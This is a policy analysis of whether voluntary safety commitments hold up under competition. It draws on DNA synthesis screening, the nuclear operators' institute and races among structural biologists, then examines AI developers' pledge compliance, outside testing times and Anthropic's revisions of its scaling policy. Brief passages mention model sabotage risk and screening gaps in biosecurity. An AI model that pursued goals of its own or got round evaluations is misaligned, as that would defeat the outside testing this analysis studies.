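Voluntary screening has still left large gaps. IFP's researchers had a short fragment of the Ebola genome shipped to a shared office, and nobody asked them any questions. Suppliers have little commercial reason to be stricter, because they pay for the checks while the benefit goes to society. IFP quotes estimates from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe that mandatory screening in Britain would be worth £3.50 to society for every £1 it cost.

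IFP also modelled an attacker who may try more than one supplier. Raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10% to 20% made almost no difference to security, but security improved rapidly once the share passed 50 to 60%. An attacker can order from a small supplier as easily as from a large one, so the number of suppliers that screen matters more than their sales. The consortium's 80% market share is therefore less reassuring than it sounds.

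### Screening rules in 2026

Leading suppliers kept their checks and asked governments to make everyone screen. The US government began with a 2024 framework, described on ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* page, that made screening by suppliers a condition of federal funding for the life sciences. On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced it with a stricter policy, which takes full effect in October 2027.

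NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy that requires anyone who receives federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with a system that the government's standards institute has verified. It must also check its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its eligibility for federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

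This works much like the penalty on outsiders in the six-firm example. A supplier that skips screening saves about £1 per order but loses all its federally funded customers. Even before the new policy, a German supplier told IFP it had adopted a better screening tool because customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that access to the US market could spread screening worldwide without a treaty.

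But a supplier with only private customers loses nothing under the new policy and still saves money by not screening. Bills in both houses of Congress would close this gap. The Senate version, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January, would direct the Commerce Department to require screening of orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a letter in June asking Congress to make screening compulsory, The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reported. By mid-November Congress had passed neither bill.

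Other governments are also moving toward mandatory screening. The European Union has drafted a law, New Zealand has introduced one, and Britain has named it a priority. As of July 2026, however, Acelas and colleagues knew of no jurisdiction that explicitly required suppliers to screen their customers.

DNA screening is closer to AI testing than Responsible Care is. In both, a company pays for checks that mainly protect other people, and it may lose business to a faster rival. But the potential loss is much larger for an AI developer. A screening flag delays about one DNA order in twenty, and a supplier that loses an order can compete for the next one on equal terms. A testing delay holds back a new AI model from all its customers at once, and the developer may fear that a rival will keep the lead. The consortium's growth shows that signatories can tolerate a small disadvantage for many years,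 but it is weak evidence that they would tolerate a large one.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. They agreed to follow its safety standards and to let its teams, which include staff from other operators, inspect their plants. All US commercial nuclear operators belong to it, so no outsider could profit from the members' caution.

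King and Lenox recount that Joseph Rees, who studied the institute in detail for a 1994 book, judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. But without non-members for comparison, nobody can say how much safer the plants would have become anyway, since they were under government regulation and their operators remembered Three Mile Island.

Rees called his book *Hostages of Each Other* because another serious accident could have turned the public and the government against every nuclear plant, so all operators had reason to worry about the least careful among them. Peer inspections through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) let them act on this worry. The industry's mutual insurer also considers INPO's assessments when it sets premiums, so a bad report costs an operator money.

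INPO could call on the power of a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but did not use it in everyday work. For this reason, Rees described the commission as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice chose to show the commission its assessment of an operator. The commission could then carry out its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

Rees also noted that few companies were involved and that government regulation reduced competition between them. The reduced competition matters most for a comparison with AI. A nuclear operator with no rival in its region keeps its customers while it repairs a reactor, whereas a frontier developer that withdraws a model for repairs may lose them. Like nuclear operators, AI companies are few and have reason to fear a disaster at any one of them. But they compete for each other's customers and still decide for themselves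 whether to release a model.

### Races between structural biologists

Companies in these three industries did not race to be first. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measured how racing affects the quality of work among structural biologists, who determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The biologists had made no pledge, but they were competing to publish first. A companion study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025), found that teams beaten to publication received 21% fewer citations, which is a penalty but far from a total loss.

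Structural biologists deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. It records when teams reached each stage of a project and scores how well each structure fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein could therefore measure both speed and quality without relying on anyone's opinion. They estimated each project's scientific potential from facts that researchers knew at the start, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. Then they compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th:

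| | High-potential projects, compared with low-potential ones |
|---|---|
| Chance of a race with another team | 4 percentage points (60%) higher |
| Time to completion | More than two months shorter |
| Quality of the structure | About 0.7 standard deviations lower |

If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of 0.7 standard deviations takes a structure from the 50th percentile to about the 24th. Because important proteins may be harder to work on, Hill and Stein controlled for complexity, which made little difference. They also looked at government-funded groups whose job is to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups care less about being first, and only about 20% of their structures appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of other teams'. The link between high potential and low quality was weaker among these groups, as one would expect if competition causes it.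 Any link that remains among them probably has another cause, so competition may account for less than 0.7 standard deviations.

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with researchers from several sciences, randomly varying how competitive a project appeared to be. Those who believed they had strong competition said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. People don't always do what they say in surveys, but these answers agree with the archive data.

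Later teams repaired most of the damage by determining the same structures again. This usually requires a new experiment, which costs about $120,000 for a typical structure. Hill and Stein estimate that such repairs have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, and that it would have been cheaper for the first teams to take more time.

This is the best measured evidence that competition leads people to cut back on checks, which the race models and experiments assumed from the start. It also suggests that the possibility of a rival can have this effect. High-potential projects were only 4 percentage points more likely to end up in a race, yet the difference in quality was large. Biologists usually can't see how far others have got, so they hurry in case someone is close. AI developers are in a similar position when rivals hide new capabilities until release. But the biologists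 had made no public promise to be careful, and other teams could redo a poor structure, whereas a developer can't take back an open-weight model after releasing it.

### Programmes that last and programmes that work

None of the three programmes lost members in large numbers. Responsible Care and the DNA consortium both gained members, even though companies outside them could share some of the benefits without the duties. This is evidence against the strongest version of the fifth claim, that signatories will leave a pledge because of outsiders. The evidence is weak, however, because programmes that collapse early usually leave little data, so the ones researchers study are likely to be those that survived.

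A programme's survival is also weak evidence that it changes what companies do. Responsible Care kept its members partly because membership required so little of them. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation may need explicit penalties, administered by people outside the industry who know enough to judge a company's performance. King later added two conditions, impartial checks on compliance and a forum where members can revise the rules, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*.

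Evidence from the chemical industry suggests that neither impartial checks nor shared exposure to a disaster is enough by itself. Certification had no measurable average effect after 2005. Chemical companies suffered together after Bhopal, much as nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island, yet members of Responsible Care cut their pollution no faster than other companies. The nuclear operators had a regulator that could close a plant after a bad inspection. They also faced less competition and had no rivals outside their safety programme, so it is unclear from this one success whether a regulator would have been enough in a more competitive industry.

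The government is now trying to change the market for synthetic DNA. Suppliers will have to prove that they screen orders or lose their federally funded customers. The policy is too new for anyone to know whether it works, and it came 17 years after the first suppliers promised to screen. AI companies that hope a common rule will soon remove their competitive disadvantage may have to wait longer than they expect.

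All these comparisons face a selection problem, because companies choose whether to join. Suppose signatories of an AI pledge test each model for six weeks and outsiders for two. If the signatories already tested for six weeks before they signed, the pledge did not cause the difference. Selection can also make a programme look less effective than it is. Responsible Care attracted companies that polluted more than their peers, perhaps because they needed its good reputation most. Among DNA suppliers, the most careful may be the most likely to join, and they are also easier to study. *Screening State of Play* acknowledges that consortium members were over-represented in its interviews.

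Researchers could partly correct for this in the chemical industry because they had records from thousands of plants, and some companies joined late or faced different pressure from regulators. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and most have signed a pledge. Researchers can still compare a company's testing before and after it signed, but its models, its rivals and the law may all have changed in the meantime.

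## What AI companies did after signing: compliance and testing time

Several research groups have checked whether AI companies kept their safety pledges. They rely mostly on what the companies publish about themselves, so a low score can mean that a company did little or disclosed little. Their audits contain little about how long testing took. Most evidence on that comes from news reports, testers and a survey of the companies.

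### Scores on the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments by July 2024. The scores were based on 30 yes-or-no questions drawn from the commitments, such as whether a company had brought in outsiders to red-team its models. Two researchers each answered every question for every company, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

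The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, the pledge may explain little of the difference.

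The companies competing hardest have the best scores. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. This is only weak evidence against the argument that competition weakened the pledge, because large developers also have more staff to write safety documents and face more scrutiny. The commitments also suited them better. Some of the other signatories hardly develop models of their own, so a promise to protect their models' trained parameters had little relevance to them.

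The scores overstate compliance with some pledges and understate it with others. Fourteen companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but half of the 16 signatories make no models that produce either. Eleven scored zero for protecting their models' parameters, although a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that their red-teaming covered every risk area named in the pledge. None of the 30 questions is about how long the tests lasted, so a company that tested for two days could earn the same points as one that tested for two months.

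### The frameworks promised in Seoul

Each signatory of the Seoul summit commitments promised to publish a safety framework. By November 2025, eight of the 20 had not done so, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included all three Chinese signatories: MiniMax, 01.ai and Zhipu (now Z.ai).

Competition doesn't obviously explain this failure. A company can write a framework while it trains its next model, so publishing one doesn't delay the model. A company might still avoid publishing for competitive reasons if it expects critics to hold it to the framework's thresholds later, but it could set thresholds so loose that they would never constrain it.

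*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. A company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would score only 54%, which is three times the median, so the median is therefore about 18%. The scores measure what the frameworks promise, not whether companies comply. Stelling and colleagues found many of the commitments too vague for anyone to judge compliance.

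An outside reviewer with access to a company's records could sometimes settle the matter. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for such reviews and notes that Anthropic and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, had already promised to commission them. An Illinois law will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028.

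### Signatories and outsiders in the AI Safety Index

The newest comparison that includes outsiders is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents and a questionnaire, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas covering 37 indicators, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The overall score is an average on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

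| Developer and model | Signed in Seoul? | Outside testing before release | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | UK AI Security Institute | 2.66 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Yes | British and US government testers, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | 2.01 |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Yes | Apollo Research, Irregular, Scale AI and others | 1.32 |
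| Z.ai, GLM-5 | Yes | None | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | No | No public mention | 0.87 |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Yes | Not specified | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek, V4 | No | No public mention | 0.47 |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | Yes | No public mention | 0.33 |

Signatories score higher than outsiders on average, but only because of the top four companies. The other three signatories, Z.ai, xAI and Mistral, average 0.62, while the two outsiders, Alibaba and DeepSeek, average 0.67, even though signing itself earns some credit in the index. Two outsiders are far too few for a firm conclusion, but signing alone seems to be a weak indicator of how a company behaves.

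The overall score is also a poor measure of testing because it covers matters such as military contracts and the treatment of whistleblowers. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, so a company that tests its models thoroughly could still lose marks for not endorsing it.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the index as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. This reading rests mainly on the reviewers' finding that four leading developers had weakened earlier promises to pause, which is weaker evidence that they test their models less than before. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C within about half a year, but the institute had added two indicators and a new reviewer, so a change that small may mean nothing. xAI fell from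 a D to an F after it failed to answer the questionnaire for the first time since the first edition.

### Do outsiders test less, or only disclose less?

The experts gave Alibaba and DeepSeek an F for risk assessment, the area that includes pre-release testing. Neither company answered the questionnaire, and neither has published tests of whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon, though they may have run such tests privately. It is also unclear whether Mistral has run them, although it signed in Seoul.

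At least one developer, Z.ai, appears to test more than it discloses, so a company's silence about testing can be misleading. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it ran its final safety evaluations on the version of its model that it released, but it has not published what those evaluations were. It also said that it had commissioned no outside tests before release, so in that respect it did less than the leading developers.

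Chinese developers also have legal duties, whether or not they signed voluntary pledges. China requires security assessments before companies offer generative AI to the public, and regulators can fine a company or suspend its service. These rules apply even to DeepSeek, which did not sign the Seoul commitments. However, no binding national rule explicitly covers the extreme risks that those commitments address, so the required assessments do not replace tests for those risks.

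Results from independent safety benchmarks depend less on what a company chooses to publish. They count toward the grade for current harms, on which Alibaba received a C−, ahead of Meta (D−) and xAI (F). The comparison is rough because the grade also covers lawsuits and scandals, which affect companies with huge consumer businesses more. Reviewers described Alibaba's benchmark results as better than expected, which suggests its F for risk assessment partly reflects poor disclosure. DeepSeek did badly on the benchmarks as well, so disclosure is probably not its only problem.

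Researchers can download an open-weight model and examine its inner workings without asking the developer, but only after its release. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that methods which require full access to a model's internals have proved most useful on open models, and that outside evaluators have not yet tried them on closed ones. An open-weight developer that discloses nothing may therefore have a better-studied model than a closed developer that publishes a long safety report.

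Public records show less testing by the two companies that did not sign than by those that did, though in Alibaba's case the true gap is probably smaller than it looks. Nobody has shown that either company reached the market sooner because it skipped a test.

### How long testers get

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shortened its safety tests, a story Semafor summarised in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that some testers had less than a week and that a tester called the change "reckless". When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework.

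This is the most direct evidence that a signatory shortened its tests under competitive pressure. It is less useful as evidence about pressure from companies that had not signed, because the rivals City AM names (Google, Meta and xAI) had all signed in Seoul. If they pushed OpenAI to hurry, a common minimum testing time might have relieved the pressure.

The drop from six months to a few days may also overstate how much testing declined. A company that has automated its tests can do more testing in a week than it could in 2023. Still, some work is hard to speed up, such as building a new test for an ability that no earlier model had.

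More precise figures exist for a few later models:

| Model or standard | Time for outside testers |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | One week |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | Two to three weeks at most |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | Two to three weeks at most |
| EU code of practice | At least 20 business days for most evaluations |

The figures for GPT-5.5 and Gemini come from the companies' answers to the Future of Life Institute and give the longest access any outside tester had. The other figures come from *Expanding External Access*, which found no developer that appeared to have given outside testers more than 20 business days. OpenAI's two to three weeks in 2026 are longer than the few days reported in 2025, but other testers of GPT-5.5 may have had much less time, so the increase doesn't prove that OpenAI reversed course.

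With three weeks or less, testers can find obvious weaknesses using existing tools, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat those that failed. Starting earlier would help, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside access rarely begins more than a few weeks before launch. If testing does start early, the developer may still change the model, so the results may be for a version that nobody will use.

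Developers could also help testers do more in the same number of days. If testers can see the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word, they need fewer samples for a reliable result. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all limited how many queries outside testers could make, though the limits were higher than for ordinary customers. Raising them would allow more testing without delaying the release.

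A shortage of available qualified testers can also limit testing, even when the developer is willing to wait. METR, which tests models for dangerous autonomy, had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate it directly because it was short of capacity and already working with OpenAI on a longer assessment.

Giving outside testers more days with a model would also leave the company's own practices largely unexamined. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that most outside testers query a model through an interface and never see the systems in which the developer uses it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that many of its staff had started using its model before outside tests were finished. The tests could still have delayed the public release, but they came too late to prevent any harm from use inside the company.

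### What gets left out before a release

Some of the slowest tests are uplift trials, in which volunteers attempt part of a dangerous task, such as planning laboratory work, either with or without the model's help. The difference between the two groups' results shows how much the model would help a real attacker. The Future of Life Institute found no such trial by the developer for any of the nine models in its index. Anthropic had run two for Claude Opus 4.6 but did not include any for its successor, Opus 4.7.

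A rushed schedule could explain this, but so could the small difference between the two models. Anthropic judged Opus 4.7 to be less capable than Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had already assessed. Repeating a long trial for every minor update might be wasteful, but a series of small updates could add up to a large change that no trial has covered.

A company can also release a model that its safety documents do not fully describe. Google DeepMind made what it called very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of safety tests, and did not mention them in the model's summary card. For details of the tests, the card referred readers to a report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. The company said it regarded the earlier model as its most recent new flagship under its safety framework. This may be reasonable, but it means the developer decides which releases are new enough to need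 a full report.

State laws in California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments by the time they release a model. The laws don't set a minimum length for the tests, so a company under pressure could meet the deadline by testing less.

### Is a 30-day delay long?

The EU code's 20 business days are about four weeks, close to the 30 days of government access that the US executive order of June 2026 allows. A four-week testing period would add one or two weeks for a developer that already gives outside testers two to three weeks, and three weeks for one that gives them a single week. The delay would be shorter if testing overlapped with launch preparations.

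Thirty days looks long compared with the time between new models. On 23 April 2026, OpenAI opened a bug bounty for GPT-5.5, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. It previewed its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about nine weeks later, on 26 June, so thirty days is nearly half of that interval.

A company that delays every model by 30 days but keeps training during the tests ends up one month behind where it would have been. Each model arrives a month late but still stays on the market for nine weeks before its successor replaces it, so the company doesn't lose half of its sales. The gap would grow with each release only if testing also slowed the training of later models.

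How much a 30-day delay matters depends on the signatory's lead over its nearest rival. A signatory that would normally release a model six months before a non-signatory could match it still leads by five months after the delay, and few customers would have a reason to switch. If the normal lead is two weeks, the non-signatory releases first and has the better model for about 16 days. If the two companies are level, the non-signatory has the better model for the full 30 days.

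The contest formula from Gan's race model gives a similar result for firms that start out equal. If two signatories wait a month and one outsider doesn't, the outsider's chance of market leadership rises from 33.3% to 35.0%. With the weaker reward for speed that Gan fits to a less dangerous race, it rises only to 33.6%. In this model, waiting a month is therefore a small handicap for a company even against an equal rival, not counting the sales it misses in that time.

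A company that hasn't signed must therefore be close behind to gain much from a 30-day delay. DeepSeek was not that close in the spring of 2026. In April it had no model in the top ten of Arena's leaderboard of AI models, which the Future of Life Institute used to choose companies for its index. The ranking doesn't show how many months behind a company is, and it predates DeepSeek's V4 model, released later that spring. A cheaper model can also win customers without matching the best one. But the rivals best placed to exploit a month's delay at OpenAI or Anthropic are each other and Google, and all three have signed.

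A 30-day wait therefore matters commercially mainly between signatories with similar models. None gains on the others if they all wait equally long, but if each sets its own testing time, as the Seoul commitments allow, the one that tests least gets the advantage usually attributed to non-signatories.

### Why companies miss their promises

Vague wording, as well as competition, could explain why a company fell short of its commitments. Wang and colleagues report that their two scorers gave different answers about a quarter of the time, and they attribute this partly to how vaguely the commitments were worded. Companies may also have interpreted the same wording differently, or chosen the interpretation that suited them.

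Some companies may also lose track of their own promises. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so compartmentalised that "I could never really tell what we had promised". Such a company could miss a testing deadline even without rivals. The cost of compliance probably matters more for smaller signatories, which would fit the low scores outside the Frontier Model Forum, but Wang and colleagues did not measure it.

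These causes can reinforce each other. A manager who wants to launch before a rival can more easily cut a test short if the pledge never specified how long it should take. An auditor who looks only at the result would then record that the pledge was vague rather than that the company broke it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the effectiveness of safety frameworks uncertain. It found few outside checks on compliance and an uneven record on earlier pledges. Most of the frameworks appeared after the Seoul summit in May 2024, so there is little evidence on whether companies will keep to them over many years and through a serious commercial setback.

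Researchers would need to know when each round of testing began and ended, when the model was otherwise ready to launch, and what rivals had just released to separate competition from the other causes. If a company's tests regularly became shorter after a rival's launch, competition would be the likely reason. Researchers could also see whether the pressure came from another signatory or from a company that hadn't signed. None of the audits includes these dates, although every developer must have them on file.

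## Company decisions: pledges weakened and releases held back

Even without internal launch dates, companies' published decisions give some evidence of how they respond to rivals. Anthropic has the fullest record because it publishes every version of its safety policy with a list of changes. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind, and in April it withheld its best model from general release. OpenAI's policy allows it to lower its safeguards if a rival does, but it twice stopped training in the second half of 2026 and shelved a model it had planned to launch.

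### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. Under Anthropic's policy, if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, the company needed a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3, for instance, mainly guards against people with modest resources who want help with chemical or biological weapons. If Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, it would pause development and deployment, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI.

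The promise always had an exception. A footnote in the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that an imminent catastrophe was likely. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception considerably. Under the new footnote, discussed in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if even one other developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

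Anthropic also loosened smaller promises before 2026, and its explanations did not mention rivals. Anthropic (2026) says it once finished a round of tests three days late. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval led to rushed work. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define each AI safety level (ASL) before its models reached the one below. Two months later it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without the detailed definition of ASL-4 it had promised in 2023, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated. These changes made it easier to keep releasing models, but they are poor evidence of outside pressure.

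### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed the language that implied the company would pause. Anthropic cited a collective-action problem. It argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do, and that if one paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge*.

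Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections and weakened mainly its promises about future models. It did this by separating the safeguards it would adopt on its own from those it recommended for the whole industry. For example, it moved protection against model theft by a hostile state from its obligations to its recommendations.

Anthropic's collective-action argument concerned a situation that, it wrote in February, "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. It kept those words in July, in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). So the company weakened its pledge because it expected that an outsider would overtake it during a pause, not because one already had.

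In an appendix, Anthropic added three competitor-contingent commitments:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
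| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall safety, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic's commitment for when it has a clear lead resembles what the winning team does in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, which is to use its lead to improve safety. The commitment also limits the damage that outsiders can do, because Anthropic only has to wait while it is ahead.

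In the appendix, Anthropic promises to delay when waiting would put it at relatively little disadvantage, either because no competitor is close or because every close competitor is careful. It makes no such promise for when a competitor is both close behind and careless, which is the situation people have in mind when they warn that outsiders will undermine a pledge. In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in any other circumstances, and by July its policy included a statement that it would "strongly consider" doing so, but neither statement commits it to pause.

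### The threshold Anthropic met in November

The commitments for a clear lead and for careful competitors apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. Under the July version, Anthropic reaches the threshold if its models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also reaches the threshold if it observes or expects AI progress at double the previous rate, plausibly because AI does much of the research, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9, a year at double speed multiplies it by 9 × 9, or 81.

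On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, in a safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had stated that the model probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since the filing is about the direction of the company's research rather than one model.

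This decision did not by itself oblige Anthropic to delay anything. If Anthropic expected to develop a highly capable model very soon, it met one of the two conditions for the commitment about a clear lead. The other was clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model. OpenAI was making strong progress toward an AI researcher planned for March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That public target is hardly clear evidence of a long lead for Anthropic, because it doesn't show what OpenAI has in-house. To trigger the commitment about careful competitors, Anthropic would need strong evidence about the safety of every rival near the threshold, which is even harder to get.

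The more likely consequence is outside scrutiny, because the policy requires an independent review if one of Anthropic's regular Risk Reports covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. Anthropic must also pursue a list of safety projects, such as logging all its critical development work. These duties are useful, but they don't require Anthropic to wait.

### Clauses on rivals at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

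In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer produced a highly dangerous model without comparable ones. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

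Google DeepMind's clause is looser. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little good unless everyone adopted them. It said its own adoption might depend on whether others did. It did not promise to confirm a particular release by a rival or to stay above the rival's standard.

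| Policy | What triggers the clause | Effect on safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | A rival passes a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | A clear lead, or strong evidence that the leading rivals are careful | Anthropic must strengthen its own and delay if necessary |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A confirmed case of a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own, but not to the rival's level |
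| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | Google DeepMind may not adopt its own in full |

Such clauses could lower standards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 80 on some scale, and a rival releases an equally dangerous model with a score of 40. If the other conditions hold, OpenAI could go down to 41, and so could any other developer with the same clause. If an outsider then releases a similar model with a score of 20, they could all go down to 21. The promise to stay above the rival prevents the careful companies from undercutting each other, but the least careful developer still determines how far they can lower their safeguards.

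The condition about overall risk should slow this down. If thousands of people can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, a second such model may add little risk. But the company making this judgement benefits from finding that the added risk is small. Anthropic has a similar incentive under its new policy when it argues that its models add little to the danger from others. It must then publish an analysis of its competitors, and the report must be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission.

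Anthropic's newer clauses could spread restraint instead. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind both had strong safeguards against a new danger, Anthropic would have to match them before going further. If all three had the same clause, an improvement by any one would oblige the others to follow. But as with the conditional pledges in the earlier models, one careless developer near the frontier would suspend the obligation. The commitment to copy a better safeguard is more robust because it needs only one careful rival, but it covers only measures cheap enough to copy.

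A developer far behind the leaders does not trigger any of the clauses that permit weaker safeguards, because its models have not reached the relevant danger level. This fits the earlier finding that an outsider must be close to the leaders to gain much from their delays. It also means that companies could cite a rival signatory's conduct, as well as an outsider's, to justify lower standards.

### Was competition the cause?

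Anthropic's account is the main evidence that competition caused the February change. Anthropic has reason to prefer this explanation, because it puts part of the blame on others. But Anthropic also promotes its caution, so admitting that it won't stop alone works against its interests. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

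In announcing the new policy, Anthropic (2026) also said that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, and more powerful models were available by the time such trials ended. Later changes to the policy support this explanation. Anthropic revised or clarified its definition of the automated research threshold in both April and July, and conceded in July that it was difficult to apply.

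Anthropic also cited a political climate hostile to regulation. It had hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, which would have spared it from acting alone. This reason is closely tied to competition, since regulation would have bound its rivals too.

Some of the safeguards may have been beyond the ability of any single company. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that found protection against the most capable state hackers was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. A company without rivals would have faced the same obstacle, but it could have waited for a solution, even if that meant a long pause, without losing its position.

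The timing of the change suggests that Anthropic's promises were about to become more demanding. The old policy had a threshold for models able to do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Once a model crossed it, Anthropic had to explain in detail how it had reduced the risk that the model would pursue goals of its own. On 10 February Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out. Two weeks later Anthropic removed both the threshold and the duty to explain. It had already begun to address the subject in reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, but the change let it avoid a rule that it expected to have trouble applying.

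Commercial motives are harder to rule out. Futurism noted that a $200 million Pentagon contract was in danger when the change was announced, but dropping the promise to pause would not have resolved that dispute, which was about Anthropic's refusal to allow mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The company's growth plans are a better reason for suspicion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry, reads the company's share prospectus as a plan to automate AI research, without which Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals. If that reading is right, Anthropic's business depended on reaching a capability that could have required it to stop under its old policy.

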